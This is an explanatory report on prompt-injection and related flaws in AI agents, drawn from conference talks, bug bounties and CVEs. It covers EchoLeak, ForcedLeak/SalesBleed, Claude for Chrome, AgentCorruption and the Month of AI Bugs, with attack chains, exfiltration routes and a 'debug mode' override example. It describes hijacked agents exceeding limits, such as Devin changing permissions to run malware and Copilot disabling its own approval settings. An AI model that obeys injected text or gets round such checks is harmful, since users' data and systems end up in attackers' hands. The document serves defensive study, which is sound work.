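# What hacker conferences and bug bounties reveal about real-world agent vulnerabilities

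## How AI agents work and how their security flaws become public

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on the results. The tools might let it read a mailbox, search the web, edit files or run programs. Companies now sell agents that handle office work, browse websites and write software. An attacker who finds a way to steer such an agent can make it do anything it could do for its owner.

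Security researchers look for ways to attack AI agents and publish many of them through four main channels: talks at hacker conferences, bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws), public records of vulnerabilities, and open competitions to attack agents. Each channel favours some kinds of finding over others. To learn from these findings, readers need to know roughly how an agent works and what leads to a flaw becoming public.

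### Model and harness

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To open a file or send a message, it needs ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and checks. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses the common shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness" and warns that many terms in the field still lack agreed definitions. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model proposes an action and the harness determines whether it happens. Security flaws can occur in either the model or the harness.

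The two halves work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it also applies to office tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to answer a customer's email about a delivery date that is listed in a spreadsheet.

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. It holds the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
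2. The model outputs a structured request to open the email. The harness runs the mail tool and adds the text of the email to the prompt.
3. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now outputs a request to open the spreadsheet. The harness opens it and adds the contents as well.
4. The model outputs a request to send a reply with the date in it. Depending on its settings, the harness sends the reply or first asks the user to approve it.
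5. The model outputs a short closing message and requests no more tools, so the loop ends.

By the fourth step, the prompt contains text from the operator, the user, the customer and whoever filled in the spreadsheet, and the model processes all of it together.

The harness's checks can have more gaps than a user might assume. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach) covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, must enforce their own limits. Human approval is also a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study Anthropic ran, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt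 partway through a session, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data and never as a command.

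Language models have no separate slot for data. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers do label the parts. Each item in a Codex prompt carries a role, and text from the system or the developer ranks above text from the user. Training can also make a model favour the higher-ranked text, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. David C describes all such measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

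Prompt injection is text that exploits this gap to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes someone telling a chatbot that it is now in debug mode and must reveal its hidden rules. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read later. David C imagines a job applicant who never touches the recruiter's system but hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The customer in the delivery example could do the same, since anyone who can email the user can add text to the agent's prompt.

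Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a person talks a model into breaking its maker's rules, such as by producing a dangerous recipe. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as somebody else's problem, even though it harms the user, whereas a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, but David C thinks the analogy is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix. OpenAI also seems to doubt that one is coming soon, since Fortune (2025) reported its view that some of these attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay.

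An injection's success rate depends on the model, the harness and the attack, and the figures become outdated within months. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a malicious email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the test runs. The email read like routine office correspondence. OpenAI says the most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks, and that filters usually miss them.

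Anthropic published a much better result in August 2026. It had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews each action. The result is strong for those 72 scenarios, but the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, and a determined attacker would study the current defence. Twenty days later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

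### Three ingredients for theft

A successful injection does little damage if the agent has nothing worth stealing and no way to send it anywhere. Attackers can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta."

The email task has all of them. The spreadsheet probably lists other customers' orders, which are private data. The incoming email is untrusted content, and the reply tool can send data out. An attacker could email a request for the whole spreadsheet instead of one date. If the model complied and the harness allowed it, the agent would send the file to the attacker as an ordinary reply. Security people call this step exfiltration, which means moving data out to where an attacker can collect it.

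Removing any one ingredient stops the theft, but the route by which data leaves can be hard to spot. An agent that cannot send email may still load an image from a web address, and that address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. According to Willison, vendors who fix these flaws usually do so by blocking the route out. OpenAI similarly says that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. Its Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outbound network requests but does not stop the injections themselves.

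The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent with permission to delete files or issue refunds can do harm without sending any data out. David C's rule of thumb, which also covers these cases, is to assume that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is a reason to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. For the delivery task, the agent needs access to only one row of the spreadsheet and one recipient.

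### From private report to public record

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The vendor may then issue an advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. No single rule governs disclosure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list common elements of a disclosure policy, such as an embargo while the supplier works on a fix, but do not require any particular policy.

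Bug bounties pay for this private report. They reward flaws that are new to the vendor and within the programme's stated scope, so the payments are poor evidence of problems the vendor already knows about. Willison describes two such cases in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Anthropic's Claude chatbot could leak a user's name, home city and employer to a hostile website. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid nothing, saying it had already found it internally. Google went further with Antigravity, a coding tool it released in November 2025, by listing data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, which made reports of them ineligible for a reward. Both decisions make financial sense, but they mean that a product's most obvious and persistent weaknesses can earn a researcher the least.

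A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which scanners and security teams use to track the flaw. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, assign the identifiers. A CVE usually comes with two other labels. The first is from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of the kinds of coding weakness behind vulnerabilities, which lets readers see when unrelated products failed for the same reason. The second is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

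*Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The NVD's base score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how exposed a given organisation is. When a vendor gives no details, the NVD's policy is to assume the worst and assign 10.0, so a 10.0 may reflect missing information. Many flaws now go without an NVD score for some time. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, announced in April 2026 that it could not keep analysing every record and would add scores and product lists only to those that meet set criteria.

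The CVE system is best suited to flaws in a named product, with an affected version and a fix that someone has to install. Under the program's rules, an authority that assigns CVE numbers should publish a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm or requires action by people outside the supplier. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can often fix a flaw without any action by customers, and in that case the rule calls for publication only if the potential harm was significant. The rules forbid refusing a number merely because the technology is AI. But they also advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, so it is debatable whether bypassing a prompt injection filter counts.

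Competitions can measure how often attacks succeed, which the other channels mostly cannot. A bounty report or a CVE shows that an attack worked at least once, but the failed attempts usually stay in the researcher's notes. When organisers invite the public to attack a set of agents under fixed rules, they can record every attempt and calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined goal. Competitions are less realistic, however, because contestants can attack only the tasks and tools that the organisers have built. Such contests now contribute to academic work. The programme that Stanford Security Lab (2026) published for a June conference includes talks by staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a presentation by the security company Gray Swan of results from a large public competition in indirect prompt injection.

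### What conference programmes measure

The best-known talks take place in Las Vegas every August at Black Hat, an expensive professional conference, and DEF CON, a larger and cheaper gathering of hackers. A review board picks Black Hat's research briefings, and Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, praised the 2026 board for selecting novel work. Selecting for novelty skews the sample of flaws presented, because a talk about the fifth product with the same mistake is unlikely to be accepted, even though the fifth case matters as much as the first to anyone studying which flaws recur. Bounty terms can also limit what speakers disclose. Plaskett describes two DEF CON speakers who presented their takeover of a wireless networking product but could not disclose the flaws themselves because these were still under a bounty embargo.

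AI has taken up more of these programmes. For *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep tagged 2,295 talks from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Black Hat, DEF CON and the smaller BSidesLV against a fixed list of 27 topics. The share of talks that discuss AI or machine learning rose by ten percentage points between the two years. In an analysis of the wording, talks combining AI with attack rose from 23 to 47, while those combining AI with defence fell from 19 to 17. By Semgrep's figures, the combined programmes were about the same size in both years, so longer schedules do not explain the doubling in talks on AI and attack.

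The 2026 half of that comparison rests on titles and abstracts, which Semgrep calls pitches. When Semgrep analysed 556 transcripts from 2025, the average tone was sceptical at all three events, and speakers admitted limits on stage that their abstracts had left out. More than half of the talks are not recorded, so nobody can check their abstracts against what the speakers said. Semgrep also sells security tools and sponsored all three events in 2026.

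*AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) classed 35 of the conference's 121 briefings, nearly 29%, as relevant to AI security. Rousseau made the count a week before the event for Straiker, a vendor of AI security products, and included talks about AI as an attacker's tool. One of these covers a Tencent team's automated system that found more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android, not in agents. Rousseau lists nine talks under language models as offensive weapons and ten under attacks on agents. Those ten make up about 8% of the briefings, a fairer figure for how much of the programme concerned breaking agents. Plaskett, who attended both Black Hat and DEF CON, also found that AI dominated Black Hat much more than DEF CON, and attributed the difference to DEF CON having no vendors.

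## Workplace and browser assistants hijacked by what they read

An assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents has two of Willison's three ingredients by design. It can see private data, and it reads text from anyone who can send an email or fill in a form. Whether an attacker can steal anything then depends largely on the third ingredient, a way to send data out. In the best-documented cases since 2025, researchers got data out through a route the vendor had overlooked.

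### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the harness searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. According to United Nations University, this material can include emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. Colleagues write most of it, but anyone outside the company can add to it by sending an email.

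In January 2025, the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot with a single email. The team published the finding that June under the name EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as a zero-click attack, meaning one that succeeds without any action by the victim. In outline, it worked like this:

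1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, and the search brings up the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes confidential details from the documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the details out of the company.

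The employee has to use Copilot at some point, but does not have to click on anything. Copilot could already read the files because the employee was entitled to see them. It failed to keep an outsider's text separate from internal data. Both ended up in the same prompt, where the text could control what happened to the data. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and expects it to turn up in other RAG chatbots and agents.

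*EchoLeak* (2025), by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, reconstructs how the attack got past three of Microsoft's defences. A classifier that looks for injected instructions failed to flag the email. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing them. The last defence was a browser rule that limits which sites a page may contact, but its list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request, and the stolen data went out through that service. Any list of approved sites can fail in this way if one of the sites passes requests on to others, whether or not a language model is involved.

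Microsoft rated the flaw critical and assigned it CVE-2025-32711. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report. Information Security Buzz notes that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw still received a CVE, probably because of the harm it could have caused. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. That is only partly reassuring, because data leaving through a Microsoft address would have been easy to overlook.

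EchoLeak was less novel than the headlines suggested. Willison called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces leaking data through an image back to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger used the technique against Microsoft's Bing assistant. Zenity also describes a 2024 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot by its own co-founder, Michael Bargury, as zero-click, so it's debatable whether EchoLeak was the first such attack. Defences had improved since 2023, and an attacker now had to get past several in a row, but after two years Microsoft had still not fully stopped data from leaking through images.

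### Bargury's case against blocking prompts

Two months after EchoLeak became public, Bargury and a colleague, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, presented attacks at Black Hat on half a dozen products. Zenity (2025) announced the attacks together as AgentFlayer. Some required one click from the user, and others required no user action.

- **ChatGPT.** Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes hijacking a user's sessions with nothing more than the user's email address. The attackers could then reach a connected Google Drive, and could alter the assistant's memory so that the effects lasted.
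- **Salesforce Einstein.** Planted entries in a customer database led the assistant to redirect customer contacts to addresses that the attacker controlled, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.
- **Microsoft Copilot Studio.** Agents that companies had built with this tool gave up customer records to an outsider.
- **Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.** The researchers steered both assistants into acting like malicious insiders.

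They also extracted secret keys through Cursor, a coding assistant, by way of a doctored support ticket.

JikGuard's *AI agents face prompt injection and persistence risks, researchers warn* (2025) reports that Zenity notified the vendors under coordinated disclosure. The demonstrations show that each attack was possible, but not how often it would work. Zenity also had a commercial interest in the talk, since it could sell its products to people worried about these attacks.

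The more lasting contribution was an argument about fixes. *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury's own account of the talk, draws its central distinction between soft and hard boundaries. A soft boundary, such as safety training or a classifier that looks for suspicious text, is meant to influence what the model decides. A hard boundary is ordinary software that prevents an action whatever the model decides, such as a mail tool that cannot send anything outside the company. If a vendor responds to a report by blocking the prompts in it, the assistant still reads text from the same strangers and has the same access, so an attacker can reword the prompt and try again.

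Bargury opened with the last slide from the previous year's talk, on hacking Microsoft Copilot, and asked whether anything had improved. According to mbgsec (2025), the answer was "they've changed — but they're not better."

That seems a little too harsh. A soft boundary that stops 99 attempts in 100 is worth having, particularly against attackers who get only a few tries. Public competitions to attack agents can measure how close real products come to that rate. But Bargury's argument is easy to test. If vendors fix the reported attack and leave the weakness, researchers should be able to break the same product again in much the same way.

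### Salesforce Agentforce: the same form, a different exit

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer and sales records, known as customer relationship management (CRM) data. Many Salesforce customers put a form called Web-to-Lead on their websites. When a visitor submits a name and an enquiry, they go directly into the CRM, where an agent may later read the record and act on it.

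In July 2025, the security company Noma Security reported that a visitor could use this form to plant instructions for the agent, a flaw that became known as ForcedLeak. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists customers' contact details, sales plans and internal communications among the data at risk. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but one of the web domains it trusted had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive stolen data there.

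Salesforce had fixes in place by September 8, six weeks after the report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the company secured the expired domain again and began enforcing a list of Trusted URLs, the only web addresses to which an agent may send anything.

A year later, Zenity got in through the same form with an attack it named SalesBleed, which Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. As before, a stranger submits a sales enquiry with hidden instructions, and the agent treats the record's contents as instructions. It then looks up other customers' accounts and leaks them.

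The only new part of Zenity's attack was how it sent the data out, which was through the Domain Name System (DNS), the system computers use to look up the numerical address behind a web address. Whoever runs a domain can see the lookups for it, so a lookup can carry information even if no web page loads. The control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak did not catch this. Zenity reported the bypass in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on August 18.

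SalesBleed did reuse ForcedLeak's main weakness, an agent that obeys text from a public form, so Bargury's prediction holds. But the case also complicates the argument, because Salesforce had done more than block Noma's prompts. It had limited where data could go, which is much closer to a hard boundary. A hard boundary is better than a soft one only if the vendor has found every way data can get out, and Salesforce's limit failed because it did not cover them all.

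Zenity's 2025 attack on Salesforce Einstein, which used planted database entries, also relied on confusion between a customer record and a command. In April 2026, between ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, Capsule Security reported that it could extract corporate data from both Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio through public forms, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a monitor that summarises AI incidents. Salesforce and Microsoft patched their products. This was a repeat for Copilot Studio too, which had leaked customer records in Zenity's talk eight months earlier.

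It is hard to see how Salesforce could keep malicious instructions from reaching the agent, since its job is to read what strangers type into a form. Limiting what the agent can look up seems more promising. Zenity told the agent to retrieve company names and deal sizes, but according to the report it could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. An agent that sorts new enquiries probably doesn't need to see the size of another customer's deal. If it couldn't, an attacker who found yet another way to get data out would have much less to take.

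### Claude for Chrome: a click that nobody made

Attackers can also hijack an assistant without injecting text, by having other software pose as the user. In 2026, researchers twice used this method to break Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that lets the Claude model read and operate web pages for the user.

The security company LayerX reported the earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, on April 27. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* explains that Anthropic's extension accepted commands from the claude.ai website. The extension checked that a message came from a claude.ai page, but not which code on the page had sent it. Other extensions can run code inside that page with the user's permission, so a malicious one could send Claude commands that seemed to come from Anthropic's site.

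Anthropic released a patch on May 6. According to The Hacker News (2026), outside callers could then only start tasks from a fixed set instead of sending Claude any prompt. This greatly reduced what an attacker could request, but the extension still had no way to identify the caller.

Manifold Security found the remaining gap within weeks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Claude extension waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but never checks that a person made the click. A malicious extension can fake the click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar, even without its own permission to open the user's mail.

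This is a closer test of Bargury's argument than Agentforce, because Anthropic's patch did restrict prompts. It removed almost all of them, but the weakness remained because the prompts had never been the cause. The attack Manifold found relied on the same flaw as ClaudeBleed. The extension acted on requests without checking who had made them, a check that software developers have known how to do for years. Neither attack depended on a model error, and training the model to recognise malicious text would not have helped.

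The flaw's severity depends on a setting. By default, Claude shows the user an approval box before it carries out the task. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", Claude carries out the task without showing the box. TechRadar reports severity scores of 7.7 (high) for the default mode and 9.6 (critical) for the automatic one. The gap may be smaller in practice, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Manifold also found that a specially written web address could open Claude's side panel directly in the automatic mode.

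Manifold reported both problems through Anthropic's bug bounty on May 21, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. According to OffSeq (2026), Anthropic is tracking the forged click as part of a broader issue. By July 14, Anthropic had released version 1.0.80 of the extension, but there was still no patch.

Accounts differ on how urgent this was. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) reports that Manifold conceded attackers cannot currently exploit the flaws. The Hacker News unpacked the current version, confirmed that both mechanisms were still there, and said that anyone running another extension with access to claude.ai was affected. The second account is more convincing for the forged click, because the reporters checked the code themselves. Even so, the victim must already have installed a malicious extension with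 the right permission, which is much harder for an attacker to arrange than sending an email.

The attacks in Zenity's next Black Hat talk, in August 2026, had no such requirement. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports zero-click attacks on five browser agents: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Microsoft Edge. The researchers could steal information and take over accounts, and in some cases gained control of the user's device. Zenity's talk the year before had also covered assistants from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Their browser agents were new products that strangers could hijack without a click, so the problem was not simply an old bug left unfixed.

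### AgentCorruption: from one agent to all of them

The damage in Copilot and Agentforce was limited to what one assistant could reach. But Zenity next found that one hijacked agent could expose all the others on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform companies use to run their own agents in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the attack chain that Zenity published on October 8. AgentCore runs each agent in a separate small virtual machine, which should contain the damage if an attacker takes one over. But an agent needs credentials, the keys or tokens that let software act on another system, and a service inside the machine supplies temporary ones on request. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard web request tool, then used one chat message to make it fetch its credentials and send them to a server they controlled.

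Those credentials also worked outside the platform, from the researchers' own computer. They gave an attacker whatever access the agent's role allowed, a role being the set of permissions that AWS attaches to an agent. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region (one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its data centres). The researchers could download the other agents' source code, read users' private conversations and retrieve stored keys for outside services. They could also call internal agents that the owner had never meant to make public.

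Most troublingly, the researchers could write to the long-term memory of other agents, where they planted an instruction to consult a web page they controlled before every answer. Unlike stolen credentials, which expire within hours, a planted memory stays until somebody finds it, and employees meanwhile keep talking to what looks like their usual company assistant.

Cornelißen points out that only the first step of the attack was new. Cloud security teams have known for years that an attacker who obtains a machine's credentials can do everything its role allows. An agent makes those credentials easier to obtain, since a sentence in a chat window may be enough. If the role had been narrow, the attack would have exposed only one agent.

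AWS disputes that any of this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told journalists that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". The company nonetheless changed both parts of the chain, according to the timeline that Cornelißen gives from Zenity's account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can reach its own credentials |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
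| February 14 | AWS moves newly deployed agents to a version of the credential service that is harder to abuse |
| April 12 | AWS closes the December report as "informative" |
| June 22 | Zenity checks again and finds the default role's permissions unchanged |
| September 29 | Zenity finds that AWS has restricted the role, which can no longer call other agents or read private conversations |

AWS's defence has some merit. Customers could write a narrower role, and cloud providers generally expect them to manage their own permissions. But people tend to keep defaults, especially when they are trying to get something working quickly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with broad access across the whole account, and concluded that AWS had favoured ease of deployment over least privilege.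 Documenting the behaviour does not make it safe when one chat message can expose every agent in an account. AWS has also restricted the role, which suggests it was not satisfied with the original.

AWS now states in its documentation that the automatically created roles are meant for development and testing, according to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*. Mitigant, which sells tests for such weaknesses, warns that companies that missed this when they deployed their agents may be running them in production with the broad role. Those companies need to check the permissions themselves.

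## Coding assistants on developers' computers: the Month of AI Bugs

A coding assistant often runs on a developer's computer, where it can edit files and run programs. The same computer may hold keys to the company's code and cloud accounts, so whoever hijacks the assistant can do a lot of damage.

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who had leaked data from Bing's assistant two years earlier, published flaws in coding assistants and similar agents almost every day on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger called the series the Month of AI Bugs. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products and, in one case, research agents in general. The last post presents a demonstration virus rather than a new flaw. According to the blog's *AgentHopper*, the virus relied on four flaws that vendors had already patched.

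That leaves 28 posts of findings. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the project's conference paper, reports over two dozen "previously unknown" vulnerabilities. This slightly overstates how many were new, because other researchers had independently found at least two of them, and Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking one.

Rehberger calls the common pattern the "AI Kill Chain". Injected text reaches the model, the agent uses its owner's permissions on the attacker's behalf (a "confused deputy"), and the harness runs the requested tool automatically. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, stresses the automatic execution because many vendors rely on getting the user's approval before each risky action. Much of the series is about tools that didn't require approval, or whose approval step an attacker could disable.

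### Stolen data and unapproved commands

About a dozen posts describe data theft, often through an image, as in EchoLeak. One example is Cline, a coding agent with more than two million downloads. According to Embrace The Red's *Cline*, an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it read a file of secret keys and leak them through an image without the user's approval. Users could make Cline ask before reading files, but any secrets already in the conversation could still leak.

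Anthropic's Claude Code asked before running commands, except for a short list that the company considered harmless. Some of these commands could contact outside servers, so an attacker could use them to leak keys through DNS lookups, the method Zenity used against Salesforce a year later. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger found the problem by giving Claude the list and asking it to look for weaknesses. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands and scores it at 7.1 (high).

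Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, had no approval step. For Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger paid for a month's access and asked Devin to look into a bug report on GitHub. The report mentioned a support tool on a website that Rehberger controlled. Devin went to the site and downloaded malware. When the operating system refused to run the file, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again, which gave Rehberger control of Devin's machine. Developers want agents to work around errors, but here doing so helped the attacker.

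Devin runs on a cloud machine, so the malware did not reach the developer's own computer, but it could still take any keys and code the user had given Devin. Amazon Q Developer, which has over a million downloads, runs inside the developer's code editor. It normally asked before running commands, but Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* shows that the assistant did not ask before running a command it classed as read-only, even though that command could start other programs.

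### GitHub Copilot and agents that change their own settings

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, could create and edit files in a project without the developer's approval. The code editor kept some of its security settings in the same project folder, including an experimental one that could turn off all approval requests. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that an attacker who hijacked Copilot could make it change that setting and then run any command on the developer's computer.

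The agent could edit project files, and its settings were stored among them, so it could give itself permissions that the user had withheld. Storing settings with the project is convenient, and letting an agent edit project files is fairly safe if none of them control the agent, but the combination created the flaw. A better filter for malicious text would have made the attack harder, but the agent could still have removed its own restrictions. Requiring a person to approve the agent's changes to those settings is a more reliable fix.

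Rehberger recommended that a person approve edits before Copilot saves them, and told Microsoft about other risky files in the project folder. Developers often use several agents on one project, so a hijacked agent might also loosen another agent's settings.

The flaw is now tracked as CVE-2025-53773. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. Microsoft rated its severity 7.8 (high), according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, found the flaw independently, which suggests an attacker could have found it too.

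Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes the same design flaw in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also had the flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Rehberger tested Kiro on its release day and reported the problem to AWS the same day.

Protecting an agent's own settings does not prevent every attack, though. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, including some that let a hijacked agent leak data or run commands through the editor's ordinary features, without needing to change its own settings.

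### How vendors responded

By the time Rehberger published, vendors had fixed the flaws in at least eight of the 28 posts and left those in at least seven open. Rehberger's dates for nine of the products show how much the responses varied:

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Amp (own settings) | Early July | Fixed within days |
| Claude Code | May 26 | Fixed June 6, with a CVE |
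| Amazon Q Developer (unapproved commands) | July 4 | Fixed July 17, no CVE |
| AWS Kiro | July 15 | Fixed by August 5, no CVE |
| GitHub Copilot | June 29 | Fixed August 12, with a CVE |
| Google Jules (hidden instructions) | May 26 | Open |
| Cline | May 29 | Open, with no sign of an assessment |
| Devin | April 6 | Open, follow-up questions unanswered |
| OpenHands | March 13 | Open, reply on publication day |

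Company size doesn't explain the pattern. Sourcegraph is far smaller than Google, yet it fixed Amp within days. Google's coding agent Jules runs on Gemini models, which often obey instructions written in invisible characters. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger first reported this weakness in the models in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug but still hadn't fixed it 18 months later.

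Willison suggests that vendors mostly left a flaw open when fixing it would have made the tool much less useful. That fits Devin, whose appeal is that it works alone with broad access. It fits Cline and OpenHands less well, since refusing to load images from unknown websites would hardly make them less useful, and neglect is a better explanation for those two. Rehberger sent both projects private reports through GitHub's security page, then had to open a public ticket with each to complain that nobody was looking at them. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* appeared 148 days after the private report. The company behind OpenHands replied the day the post appeared, although Rehberger had also emailed it the day before.

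Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) gives accountability and faster fixes as the reasons for naming unresponsive vendors. In the posts on unfixed flaws, Rehberger adds that users need to know about a risk to protect themselves, and that the vendors had at least the customary 90 days before he published. But attackers can read the posts too. Rehberger withheld the core of the Cline attack for this reason, though the first OpenHands post included the attack text while the flaw was still open.

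Even vendors that fixed a flaw did not always tell their customers. AWS asked Rehberger to delay publishing the Amazon Q flaw for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE, then declined to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger couldn't tell what this meant, and it seems to contradict the demonstration, in which the developer only had to ask about a file containing malicious text. AWS published a bulletin in October, still without a CVE. The Copilot and Amazon Q flaws had the same consequence for a victim, but only Copilot's appears in the CVE list, so comparing the two products by CVE count would be misleading.

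### The dispute over user approval

In its October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS argues that the unapproved commands in Amazon Q required an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file", and that the Kiro attack required access to the developer's computer. Robert Brennan of OpenHands made a similar argument in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (2025), five days after Rehberger's first post on OpenHands. Brennan argues that an attacker would have to persuade a user to point the agent at something malicious, and that this is about as easy as persuading someone to install a random software package. Brennan had not yet seen a real attack on OpenHands.

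Brennan's comparison is partly right, because developers run strangers' code all the time and usually come to no harm. But they choose to trust a package when they install it, and they make no such choice when an agent reads a bug report. Rehberger asked Devin only to look into a report, and Devin went to the malicious website on its own. Developers also use agents to check whether unfamiliar code is safe, and the AI Now Institute found that this code can hijack the agent reviewing it. Advice to open only trusted material doesn't help here, because the agent has to read the code before anyone knows whether to trust it.

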